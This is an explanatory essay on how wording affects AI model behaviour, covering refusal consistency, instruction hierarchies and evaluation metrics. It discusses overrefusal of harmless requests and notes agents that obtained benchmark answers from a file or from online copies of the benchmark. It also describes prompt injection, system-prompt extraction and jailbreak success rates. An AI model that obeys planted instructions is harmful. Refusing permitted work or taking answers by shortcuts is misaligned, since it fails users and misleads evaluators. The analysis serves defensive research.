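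The same holds for a reworded forbidden request, except that the correct answer is a refusal. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), models should treat disguised disallowed content as if it were direct. An invariant model responds to every rewording as it does to the plain request, so if it wrongly agrees to the plain request, it will agree to the rewordings too.

Like any other behaviour, refusal can be oversensitive to wording, as when a model refuses a request but accepts a paraphrase of it. A model can also miss a change in the task and refuse an innocent request because it resembles a forbidden one, which developers call overrefusal. In one kind of test for overrefusal, testers tell the model a password, say that it is not confidential, and then ask for it. A model that has only learned to refuse whenever the word "password" appears will fail.

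Whether a refusal should extend to a reworded request depends, as with any task, on whether the two requests count as paraphrases. OpenAI wants its models to refuse tips for getting away with shoplifting but to help a shop owner who asks which methods to look out for. The company concedes that this is "not ideal", because the answers overlap and a thief can pose as a shopkeeper. It treats such deception as misuse by a person rather than misbehaviour by the model. Here the stated purpose changes the right response, so a model that treated both requests the same way would get one of them wrong.

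Irpan and colleagues (2025) applied consistency training to irrelevant cues, such as a user's guess at the answer to a factual question, and to manipulative framing, such as a story meant to talk the model out of a refusal. They treated both as the same problem, an addition to the prompt that should not change the response. The developer trains the model to respond to the prompt with the addition as it did to the plain prompt. This requires no separate list of correct answers, but if the response to the plain prompt is mistaken, training spreads the mistake to all the prompt's variants. Developers must also decide which additions are irrelevant, and the shopkeeper's explanation shows that some are relevant.

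Invariance to paraphrases of the user's request does not cover prompt injection, because the instruction an attacker plants is not a paraphrase of that request. A model that obeyed the planted instruction however it was worded would be invariant to the attacker's phrasing and still under the attacker's control. The model needs to consider that the instruction came from someone with no authority to give it.

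### What a model can tell from the text

A model can't tell from a misspelling alone whether a tired user typed it or an opponent selected it after a hundred trials, but it should do the task in either case. It also usually doesn't need to know why someone has reworded a forbidden request. The opponent's purpose matters mainly to the tester, who has to decide whether to sample wordings by how often people use them or search for the ones the model handles worst.

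A model needs to know the source of an instruction as well as its wording. It should follow "Reply in Spanish" when the user writes it, but not when the sentence appears in a web page that the user wants summarised in English. A rule based only on the wording would treat both cases the same way and get one of them wrong. This is true even if nobody means any harm, since the page may simply be addressing other readers.

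The notation M(I, x) separates the instruction I from the input x, but the model usually receives them as one run of text, which Zhu and colleagues write as [P, x], where P is the prompt. Chat systems mark the source of text by dividing a conversation into messages with roles, such as developer, user or tool. A tool message carries a program's output, such as the text of a web page. The application sets these roles, so text from a web page keeps the tool role even if it includes a false claim to a higher one.

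Roles settle whether a model should follow an instruction only in clear cases. For example, a user may paste an article into a message without quotation marks, and the article may contain an instruction that the user never noticed. OpenAI tells its models to try to identify where pasted material begins and ends, to treat it as quoted text, and to ask before doing anything with serious consequences. It also warns developers that, without clear formatting, telling planted instructions from real ones can be "extremely difficult" for a model.

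These rules also complicate the earlier idea that layout never changes a task. Tran's checks found that adding quotation marks around a text always preserved its meaning. Under OpenAI's rules, quotation marks remove an instruction's authority by default, so the same edit can change what the model should do. A sensible model would still answer someone who puts their own request in quotation marks out of habit, because they probably want an answer. But a model trained to treat all punctuation as noise would lose one way to tell instructions from the material they apply to.

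Wording also matters because users can pass their authority on to text they give the model. "Summarise this email" gives the email's contents no authority, while "do what this email asks" gives them a good deal. A user who writes "Deal with this email" might mean either. Two people who want the same thing can therefore word it differently and give the same email different amounts of authority without realising it.

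### Ranking the sources of instructions

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of instructions to determine whose instruction prevails in a conflict. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea at OpenAI in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, which compares the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, including programs from strangers. Operating systems solved that problem by giving programs different rights. The proposed ranking put the system message, which in their account came from the application's developer, above the user, and the user above third-party content such as search results.

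A model that ranks instructions by their source should still follow some of the lower-ranked ones. Wallace and colleagues call a lower-ranked instruction aligned if it fits the goals and rules of the higher-ranked ones, and misaligned otherwise. If a developer has set up a model to sell cars and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, the request is aligned and the model should comply. If the customer tries to cancel the developer's rules, that instruction is misaligned, and the model should ignore it where possible and otherwise refuse.

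They created training data for each side of this distinction. For aligned instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels of the ranking, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the instruction. This has the same form as consistency training, except that the added text the model learns to ignore is a command.

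A model can ignore a command and still process the text that contains it. In one training example from Wallace and colleagues, the developer's task is to identify the main verbs in the user's input, and the input is an instruction to become a greeting bot and output a greeting. The correct answer is "are, output", the verbs in that text. For narrow tasks like this, Wallace and colleagues say that no instruction in the input is ever aligned. They advise developers to put the task definition in the system message and the input in a separate message, so that the model can distinguish them.

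In tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the training improved defence by 63% against attempts to extract the system message. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training, rose by more than 30%, although the training data included no jailbreaks. The model also ignored or refused some harmless queries more often, but Wallace and colleagues expected more data to fix this.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, put the ranking into a formula. Their order is system, developer, user, tool, from highest to lowest. Each role's instructions define a set Cᵢ of acceptable responses. Starting with B₀, the set of all possible responses, the model goes down the ranking and narrows the set wherever it can:

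Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response belongs to both; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN. B₁ then contains every response without the PIN. If the user asks for a reply in Spanish, some responses satisfy both instructions, so B₂ contains the Spanish responses without the PIN. If the user asks for the PIN instead, no response satisfies both, so B₂ is the same as B₁.

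The formula handles contradictions well but prompt injection less well, because a planted instruction often contradicts nothing. If a web page contains an instruction to add a certain link to the answer, and the user only asked for a summary, a summary with the link satisfies both, so the formula, read literally, has the model add the link. To prevent this, one has to read the user's request as ruling out anything the user did not ask for, or give web pages no authority at all. Wallace and colleagues avoid the problem by counting instructions that are merely unrelated to the higher-ranked ones as misaligned. But the car-selling model should then also decline to explain a physics equation, which makes it less useful to honest users.

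OpenAI's current rules give such material no authority by default:

| Level | Where its instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec, which nothing in a conversation can override |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or system messages |
| Developer | The customer who builds an application on the model |
| User | The person using the application |
| Guideline | Defaults that context alone can override |
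| No authority | Tool outputs, quoted text, attached files, images, and the model's own earlier messages |

This order appears in the October 2025 version, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to it in the December 2025 and August 2026 updates. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the basic idea behind choosing between instructions simple. Applying it is harder, because giving text read through tools no authority by default would make some useful work impossible. A programmer who asks for a new feature expects the model to follow the project's coding instruction files, even though it reads them through a tool. Wallace and colleagues assumed in 2024 that the model should follow no instructions it met while browsing or using tools.

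OpenAI now lets a model infer that the user has given a tool output some authority. The model should ignore instructions clearly unrelated to the task and follow low-risk ones that the user clearly intended. If an instruction may be intended but could have serious effects, the model should ask. In the remaining cases, it should make its best guess and say so prominently. A file of instructions in the project's folder deserves more trust than a stray file in the downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. These rules depend on the model's judgment as much as on the source's rank. OpenAI states that its released models do not yet fully reflect the document.

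Like OpenAI, Anthropic bases authority on a party's role rather than on how an instruction is phrased. Its 2026 constitution for Claude names three "principals" whom the model serves: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. The author of a web page or an email is not among them. Anthropic can also issue more specific guidelines, on subjects such as jailbreaks and tool use, and it wants Claude to put these ahead of general helpfulness.

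### How well models keep to the ranking

A model may fail a test of the ranking because it follows the wrong source, or because it follows the right one but the task is too difficult for it. It can also pass by refusing everything suspicious. Guo and colleagues designed their training set to avoid these problems. The tasks are easy, such as including a certain word in the response, and a short program, rather than an LLM judge, checks each result. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure.

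The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, to train GPT-5-Mini, a small model from 2025. During training, a second model kept writing new conflicting messages aimed at GPT-5-Mini's current weaknesses. The table gives some results as percentages.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the system message against the user | 84 | 95 |
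| Keeps to the system message against the developer | 86 | 86 |
| Keeps to the developer's message against the user | 83 | 95 |
| Withstands people who adapt their attacks | 63.8 | 88.2 |
| Accepts harmless requests that look forbidden (their own test) | 79 | 100 |
| Accepts harmless requests that look forbidden (TensorTrust) | 91 | 90 |
| Wins against OpenAI's older o1 model in chat | 71 | 66 |

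Before training, the model broke the ranking in roughly one in six of the conflicts in the first three rows. Training removed most of those failures in two of the rows and none in the other. The model scored perfectly on harmless requests, but those tasks were much like the ones in its training data. The TensorTrust result, which stayed level, is therefore better evidence that the model did not simply learn to refuse more. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

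People who could adapt their attacks succeeded far more often than the fixed conflicts in the first three rows, and they still succeeded about 12% of the time after training. This is the difference between E and M again, because a person who watches the model's responses moves towards the cases where the ranking fails, while a fixed set of conflicts only samples the ways it can fail.

More recent models do much better on their developers' tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a success rate of 99.99% when users try to override higher-ranked instructions. Against instructions planted in third-party content, the rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. An automated attacker wrote these tests, so they are much harder than ordinary use. But the 99.79% is an average over attempts, and an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If every attempt succeeded independently with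 the same probability, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − 0.9979ⁿ

The chance of at least one success is about 19% over 100 attempts and passes one half at 330. At the earlier rate of 96.23%, it would have been about 98% over 100 attempts. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. The true chance would be lower if some targets withstand every attempt, and higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

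For jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, OpenAI uses a measure closer to M. An attacker gets n attempts, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI reports an improvement over earlier models on this measure, against attackers quite different from those used in training. These tests leave out the separate safeguards in OpenAI's products, so the products should be harder to break than the model alone.

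Most of these figures come from the company that built the models, and they cover only some of the possible conflicts. *IH-Challenge* ranks four sources, which makes six pairs, and reports results on plain conflicts for three of those pairs. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that no published method had trained models to follow a ranking of more than three or four levels or tested every pair. It proposes five levels, which makes ten pairs, and a training objective that penalises violations more heavily when they override a higher level.

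### Does following any phrasing help an attacker?

A model that responded only to standard phrasing would fail many honest users, but it would also miss many planted instructions. Training it to handle slang, misspellings and indirect requests removes this accidental protection. The ability to repair a damaged instruction, which helped so much in Agrawal and colleagues' tests, would work equally well on a damaged instruction in a web page. Guo and colleagues also point out that training models to follow instructions can make them more likely to comply with malicious requests.

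Some evidence suggests that the two aims conflict. Wallace and colleagues observe that a model could escape prompt injection by never following lower-ranked text, but that this would "greatly damage" its ability to follow instructions. Their own milder training made the model refuse more harmless queries. After Guo and colleagues' training, GPT-5-Mini's win rate in chat fell by five points, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The comparison is only between the model before and after this training, so these losses may be a side effect of further training of any kind.

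Other results suggest that the conflict is avoidable. After the same training, GPT-5-Mini scored about the same on difficult science and mathematics questions and was no more likely to refuse the harmless requests in TensorTrust. When Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% and the model stayed as helpful. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is harder to manipulate than its predecessors and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

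Understanding an instruction and obeying it are also separate abilities. A model has to understand a planted instruction to translate it, summarise it or warn the user about it, much as a person can read a fraudulent email without sending any money. Failure to understand is a poor defence because a persistent attacker can try other wordings. It stops only careless attackers, and it does the most harm to honest users, who may give up after one or two attempts.

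None of these experiments isolates the effect of tolerance for phrasing. A developer could isolate it by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a single wording per task and the other with many, and then planting the same instructions in the material that both copies read. If the copy trained on many wordings followed more of the planted instructions, tolerance would carry a real risk. Repeating the comparison after training both copies on an instruction hierarchy would show whether the hierarchy removes that risk.

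## The view that the stakes should set how much failure is acceptable

Suppose a company knows that its model gets 2% of honest requests wrong because of how people word them. Someone using the model to think up names for a shop can accept that, but a hospital that lets it send out dosage instructions can't. On this view, the people who deploy a model should decide how many wording failures to accept based on how serious a failure would be.

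Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, apply this view to agents, which are models that take actions such as issuing refunds or editing files. They argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. A programmer whose coding assistant misreads a request can reject the code and reword the request, but an unattended customer-service agent that misreads a request issues the wrong refund. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be, in their words, "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system".

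### What a human check is worth

A rough calculation shows how much difference a reviewer makes. Let B be the average benefit of having the model handle a request, and L the loss from a failure that nobody catches. Without a reviewer, the model is worth using only if its failure rate f satisfies

f < B / L

A reviewer who costs r per request and catches a share d of the failures changes the limit to

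f < (B − r) / ((1 − d) × L)

Suppose each request brings a benefit of $2 and an uncaught failure costs $100. An unattended model can fail on up to 2% of requests without losing money. Adding a reviewer who costs $1 per request and catches 90% of failures raises that limit to 10%. At a 10% failure rate, the model would lose an average of $8 per request without the reviewer.

The result depends heavily on how attentive the reviewer is. If the reviewer catches only half the failures, the limit returns to 2%, and the company would be paying for a check that doesn't let it accept a higher failure rate from the model. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that people may over-trust agents because the text is fluent or because people tend to defer to automated systems. A company therefore needs to measure what share of failures its reviewers catch before it relies on them to justify using a less reliable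 model.

### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

Rabanser and colleagues draw on industries that already link reliability to how much harm a failure would do. Aviation regulators class failures from minor to catastrophic and aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nuclear risk assessments estimate how often each kind of accident would happen and its consequences, including radiation doses, health effects and economic costs.

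These methods don't transfer directly to language models, as Rabanser and colleagues accept. Measuring a failure rate requires an agreed definition of failure, a known distribution of demands and stable operating conditions. Nobody can list the sentences users will write the way engineers can list the temperatures and loads an aircraft will meet. An agent may also reach the right result by unsafe means, and its operating conditions change as software and users change. Aviation therefore supports grading requirements by severity more than it supports any particular failure rate.

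Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable, so nobody needs to measure reliability separately. They agree that this holds for a model that never errs, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that, in their own tests, reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases. They add that two models with the same accuracy can differ in how consistently they fail. If a model always fails on the same tasks, a company can send those tasks to staff, but it can't do this if the failures change from run to run.

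The objection is partly right about wording, because greater capability limits the harm that rewording can do. If a model has accuracy a under each of two wordings, the wording determines whether the model answers correctly on at most 2 × (1 − a) of the questions, which is 40% at 80% accuracy and 2% at 99%. However, 2% is still too much for some uses, and 99% accuracy under a benchmark's wording doesn't guarantee 99% under a user's.

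The other objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool, for example, shouldn't return the same ideas every time. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can leave out or reweight any of their measures that don't suit the application. The objection hardly applies to invariance, because a tool can produce different ideas under every wording and still be invariant, as long as the ideas are equally good.

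### Measures for different users

*State of What Art?* argues that the right measure depends on the purpose of the evaluation, and proposes a different one for each of several users. The invented example below shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Two models classify customers' emails as complaints or not, and the table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Wording | Share of users | Model A | Model B |
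|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this email a complaint?" | 40% | 96 | 82 |
| "Say whether the customer is complaining" | 30% | 94 | 84 |
| "Complaint or not?" | 20% | 92 | 80 |
| "Sort this email: complaint / other" | 8% | 71 | 83 |
| "Ascertain whether this correspondence constitutes a complaint" | 2% | 47 | 81 |

The common measures rank these models differently:

| Measure | Whom it serves | Model A | Model B | Better model |
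|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | A developer who will put every input into one tested template | 96 | 84 | A |
| Mean accuracy | A model developer reporting general performance | 80 | 82 | B |
| Median | Someone asking how a typical wording does | 92 | 82 | A |
| 25% quantile | Someone concerned about users with unlucky wordings | 71 | 81 | B |
| Worst-case accuracy | A deployer who can't accept a bad result under any listed wording | 47 | 80 | B |
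| Spread (best minus worst) | A tester deciding whether to trust a score from one prompt | 49 | 4 | B |
| Mean weighted by users | A company that knows how its customers write | 91.6 | 82.3 | A |

A company that writes the prompt itself should choose Model A and use the first wording. It should also confirm the score on fresh inputs, as *State of What Art?* advises, because that wording may have scored highest by chance. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that even with 200 examples, the prompt that most often ranked first typically did so in no more than 60% of repeated evaluations.

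For a chatbot or a platform with many tasks, *State of What Art?* proposes a combined score:

best × (1 − (best − mean))

Model A scores 0.81 and Model B 0.82, so they are nearly equal. The measure seems questionable for ordinary chatbot users because it gives a lot of weight to the best wording, which most of them will never find.

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, recommend looking at the whole distribution of scores across wordings. They link the 5% quantile (the score below which 5% of wordings fall) to users with no experience of writing prompts, the median to typical performance, and the 95% quantile to an expert. With only five wordings, the 5% quantile is the worst score, so a tester needs many more for it to be useful.

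Testing every wording on every question is expensive, so their method, PromptEval, tests a small sample of the combinations and predicts the rest from

P(correct) = σ(θᵢ − βⱼ)

Here θᵢ measures how well wording i works, βⱼ measures how hard question j is, and σ converts the difference into a probability. For 100 templates on the MMLU exam questions, the method estimated quantiles accurately with about as many evaluations as testing two templates in full. Extreme quantiles, which matter most when the stakes are high, needed more data.

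The formula also assumes that a good wording helps equally, on the scale of θ, with every question. It leaves out cases where a wording helps with some questions and hurts with others, so PromptEval can estimate well how average scores vary across wordings while providing little information about how stable performance is on each question.

### A measure that ignores correctness

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measure sensitivity without asking whether any answer is right. They give a model N versions of a prompt, x₁ to x_N, and record its responses, y₁ to y_N. They then calculate how much the probability of each response changes when another version replaces the prompt that produced it:

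ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |log(P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ))|

Lⱼ is the length of response yⱼ in tokens. POSIX is the average of ψ over all the prompts in a dataset, and a lower value means less sensitivity.

Accuracy figures alone are not enough to calculate ψ. But suppose both models answer "Yes" or "No" in a single token, and for one email their probabilities of "Yes" under the five wordings equal the accuracies in the table. Model A then answers "Yes" four times and "No" once, and its ψ is 0.58. Model B answers "Yes" every time with nearly the same confidence, and its ψ is 0.02. These values don't depend on whether the email is a complaint. If it isn't, Model B is wrong under all five wordings but still looks almost perfectly stable.

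POSIX is therefore useful for diagnosing a model but not for deciding whether it is good enough to deploy. Unlike accuracy, it can detect a change in the model's confidence before the answer changes. But as Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge, it can also penalise a model for expressing an equally good answer in different words.

This makes some of their results hard to interpret. They tested eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On open-ended requests, paraphrasing gave a score of 0.25 for the base version of Llama-2 and 0.66 for its chat version. That might mean further training made the model less reliable, or only that it made the model more fixed in its phrasing. The effect of demonstrations was clearer. On MMLU, a single demonstration reduced the base model's sensitivity to paraphrase from 0.160 to 0.035.

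### Two studies of best and worst wordings

These distinctions first seemed urgent because of evidence from models that are now obsolete. *State of What Art?* covers 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million instances, each of which is one input run with one wording on one model. The main results come from 16 open models, and a smaller test used four OpenAI models. A language model wrote most of the paraphrases, and the researchers removed the faulty ones, leaving roughly 200 per task.

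The ranking of models often depended on the wording. In 15 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases, the researchers found two valid wordings that produced mostly opposite rankings. These were the most extreme pairs among many, so two wordings picked at random would usually produce more similar rankings.

The choice of measure also changed the ranking. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon and Vicuna, two early open models, tied for first at 74% when scored on their best templates, but their mean accuracies were 17% and 15%. Either model could have worked for a developer who had found the right template but would have failed most people who wrote their own. A simple rule about vocabulary would not have helped, because replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised a larger one's by 46.

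The BIG-bench tasks used exact matching, which the researchers call somewhat strict, so Hua and colleagues' criticism of rigid scoring applies to that part of the study. The study's measures include no worst-case score. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) focused on that score in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. They took a small set of user requests, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and corrected these by hand. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's answers with its own, so a score of 50% means the model's answers were judged as good as GPT-4 Turbo's.

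Llama-2-70B-chat, a Meta model from 2023, averaged 29.18%. When Cao and colleagues counted only the worst wording for each request, it scored 9.38%, and with the best wording for each it scored 54.86%, a gap of 45.48 points. Later papers still cite these results. No single prompt scored 9.38%, because the worst wording differed from request to request, but Sadrieh's October 2026 paper describes the figure as the score of the model's worst prompt. The figure is also a win rate against a stronger model, so it doesn't mean that the model answered only 9% of requests correctly.

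The gap between the best and worst scores grows with the number of wordings tried, as it did with Sclar and colleagues' layouts. The model's worst score was 21.01% with two wordings per request, 13.95% with five and 9.38% with all eleven, and it was still falling slowly. Random variation can produce the same pattern. If wording had no effect and each answer independently had a 29% chance of winning, the gap over eleven tries would be about 98 points. The real gap is far smaller, but without repeated runs of the same wording, nobody can tell how much of it wording caused.

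Cao and colleagues' attempts to avoid bad wordings are more informative for a deployer. The worst wording for one model was rarely the worst for another. When asked to choose between its best and worst wordings, Llama-2-70B-chat picked the better one only 59% of the time. Combining the model's predictions across all the paraphrases worked better and produced a single score of 31.36%, slightly above its previous average. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the same method produced a single score of 17.26%, which was above its previous worst score of 4.83% but below its previous average of 23.97%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the stakes, and the method takes several times as much computation.

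### How much a test without failures can establish

Once a deployer has chosen a tolerable failure rate, a tester has to show that the model meets it. The calculation applied earlier to three wordings works for any number of independent trials. If the model passes n of them without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is given by

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

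| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| About 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the figure for a tenth of a per cent, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the one for a billionth. A tester can run 300 trials by hand and a few thousand with automatic scoring, but no one can demonstrate an aviation-style failure rate by running trials.

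Small tests can easily miss rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of passing a well-known set of 313 prompts without a single failure. The same calculation applies to failures caused by how an instruction is worded.

The limit applies only to the population the tester samples from. Suppose the tester draws 300 real requests, each with its own wording and input, and the model gets them all right. The failure rate among all requests from that source is then probably below 1%. But the model could still fail every time on a wording that accounts for 0.5% of requests, since there is a 22% chance that none of the 300 requests would use that wording.

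The trials also have to be independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns against treating invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials, and wordings by one author raise the same problem. Suppose ten people each write 30 wordings, and the correlation between failures on the same person's wordings is 0.2. A standard correction treats the 300 trials as equivalent to only about 44 independent ones, which raises the upper limit from 1% to about 6.6%. Paraphrases that one language model wrote from one original may be equivalent to even fewer independent trials.

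Above all, the result covers only wordings from the source that the tester sampled. Three hundred successes with graduate students' definitions do not reliably show how often the system will fail for customers who type on a phone in their second language. The result also covers only the tasks that the tester sampled. To show with 95% confidence overall that the failure rate is below 1% on each of 20 tasks, a tester needs about 600 trials per task without a failure. A system meant for any new task will also be given tasks that did not exist when the tester drew the sample.

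When the acceptable failure rate is too low to test, a deployer can limit the harm a failure does. Rabanser and colleagues suggest placing small, verifiable checks around an agent, such as a rule that blocks refunds above a fixed amount. If the agent fails once in 1,000 requests and the check misses one in 1,000 of those failures, harm occurs once in a million requests. Testers can measure the two rates separately, but the check has to be good at catching the particular failures that odd wordings cause.

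### Wordings that hardly anyone uses

Critics of worst-case scores can reply that these scores give too much weight to wordings people rarely use. Model A's worst-case accuracy is 47% because of a stilted sentence that 2% of users would write. When wordings are weighted by actual use, Model A's error rate is 8.4% and Model B's is 17.7%, so choosing Model B for its better worst case would roughly double the number of mistakes.

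This reply is convincing for low-stakes uses. Worst-case accuracy is also flawed because it can fall but never rise as testers add wordings, so two models' scores are comparable only if testers used the same set for both.

But rare wordings are not spread evenly among users. People who write formally, in a dialect or in a second language may use an unusual wording every time, so an error that looks negligible in the average can fall repeatedly on the same people. Unusual wording can also go with higher stakes. The expected error, which weights each wording's error rate e(w) by its share of users p(w), counts every mistake equally. A deployer who cares about consequences should also multiply by L(w), the average loss from an error under that wording, and minimise

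Σ p(w) × e(w) × L(w)

Suppose the stilted sentence comes mostly from a legal department, which forwards the emails most likely to end in court. If an error on one of those emails does more than about 15 times as much harm as an ordinary error, Model B becomes the better choice, even though only 2% of requests use that wording. The reply is therefore a good argument against counting every conceivable wording equally, but it doesn't justify ignoring rare ones. Calculating a low quantile separately for each important group of users avoids most of the problem.

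### Who sets the number

Rabanser and colleagues propose that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to live use, but they don't say what the minimums should be. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* lets the workflow's owner set the maximum error rate, and uses 0.1% only as an illustration. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues call a model highly robust if its sensitivity score is below 0.1, but the cut-off is the same for a brainstorming tool and a payment system.

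It makes sense for deployers to set the acceptable failure rate because they know how much harm a failure would do. The developer of a general model doesn't, since the same model may be used both to suggest shop names and to approve refunds. Developers could still publish how scores vary across a large, described set of wordings. Deployers could then find the quantile that matters to them and test the model again on their own users' requests. A deployer who has only an average score can't tell Model A from Model B.

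## Whether recent models still depend on how a task is worded

Recent models still depend on wording, though less than the models of 2023 did. In recent tests, rewording an instruction reduced strong general-purpose models' successes by between an undetectable amount and about a sixth. Models that control robots lost far more. The results vary partly because of real differences between models and partly because the tests differed in their tasks and in how failures were counted.

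### Fifteen agents and five paraphrases per task

Rabanser and colleagues made the widest comparison, testing 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and all three companies have released newer models since.

Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from an airline's customers, such as booking changes and refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other people had found errors in the remaining 24.

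GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of the instructions for each task. If A₀ is an agent's accuracy with the original instructions and Aₚ its accuracy with the paraphrases, its prompt-robustness ratio is

R = min(Aₚ / A₀, 1)

An agent that loses none of its successes scores 1, and one that loses a tenth of them scores 0.9. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes one value of R per agent across the two benchmarks, ranging from 0.76 to 0.96 with a median of 0.87. An agent with the median score that completes 80% of tasks as originally worded would complete about 70% after rewording.

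The researchers also made tools fail at random, with timeouts and error messages, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. For 13 of the 15 agents, rewording the instructions did more harm than either of these changes. The tool failures did not measurably harm eight of the agents. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern counterintuitive. A plausible explanation is that a failed tool usually returns an error, which prompts the agent to try again, whereas nothing alerts an agent that has misread its instructions.

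More capable agents were not clearly more robust. The four most accurate agents, which completed 75–80% of tasks, had ratios (R) between 0.84 and 0.90. The three least accurate completed 17–28% and had ratios between 0.83 and 0.91. Across all 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and R is about 0.12. The researchers report, however, that the latest models generally show modest improvements and that robustness tends to rise with model size. Both findings can be true, because a trend within one company's models can disappear when agents from three companies and several generations are pooled.

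These figures come from a corrected version of the experiment. The team had discovered that agents could get the GAIA answers in several ways, including from a file that held the answer and from copies of the benchmark online. Such shortcuts could make rewording seem to matter less or more than it does. An agent that reads the answer from a file doesn't need to understand the question, but one that searches the web for the question's exact text may find nothing after a paraphrase.

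### What the cap and the averages hide

Because R cannot exceed 1, an agent that improves under paraphrase gets the same score as one that stays the same. An agent whose accuracy rises from 50% to 60% gets a perfect score, even though its performance depended on the wording.

The cap also turns some random variation into apparent harm. Suppose wording has no effect, and chance alone makes the uncapped ratio vary around 1 with a standard deviation of s. The cap removes the lucky results and keeps the unlucky ones. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the average value of R is

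1 − s/√(2π), or roughly 1 − 0.4s

If s is 0.05, an agent unaffected by wording would average 0.98. Chance alone would produce the median of 0.87 only if s were about 0.33, which is implausibly large for an average over many tasks and runs. Chance therefore accounts for a few hundredths of the loss, perhaps more for the weakest agents, whose small A₀ makes the ratio unstable.

Averaging over tasks can also hide gains and losses that offset each other. An agent that drops from 80 successes in 100 tasks to 72 has an R of 0.9 whether it lost 8 tasks and gained none, or lost 20 and gained 12.

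Averaging over the five paraphrases also hides whether an agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks, which matters to users. Suppose two agents solve every task with the original instructions and have an R of 0.8. The first fails a fifth of the tasks under all five paraphrases, while the second fails each task under just one of the five. A user of the second agent who notices a failure can reword the request and will probably succeed, but a user of the first will have to find wording close to the original.

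GPT-4o's paraphrases may also have accidentally changed a few tasks, since a small error in a date or a refund condition is enough to make the expected result wrong. Even allowing for that, a median loss of 13% is too large to dismiss, because the agents faced only five ordinary versions of each task, rather than wordings sought out or written to make them fail.

### Ten related prompts that must all pass

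*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* builds a stricter test from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a reply in JSON. A language model wrote nine variants of each request. Three only reword the request, three add a compatible requirement, and three alter a requirement or the task. For example, one original request asks for a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words. One variant rewords it and keeps the same minimum, another also asks for plain text with blank lines between paragraphs, and another asks for around 450 words.

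The measure, reliable@k, is the share of groups in which the model passes all k prompts, so a model that passes nine out of ten gets no credit for that group. The researchers tested 46 models, and the table shows the scores of four of them in per cent.

| Model | Original alone | Original and three rewordings | Original and three with an added requirement | Original and three altered | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
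| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

GPT-5 did best, but it still fell by 18.3% in relative terms, from 95.9% to 78.4%. Part of that drop comes from the measure. If GPT-5 failed each prompt independently with a probability of 4.1%, its chance of passing all ten would be

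0.959¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

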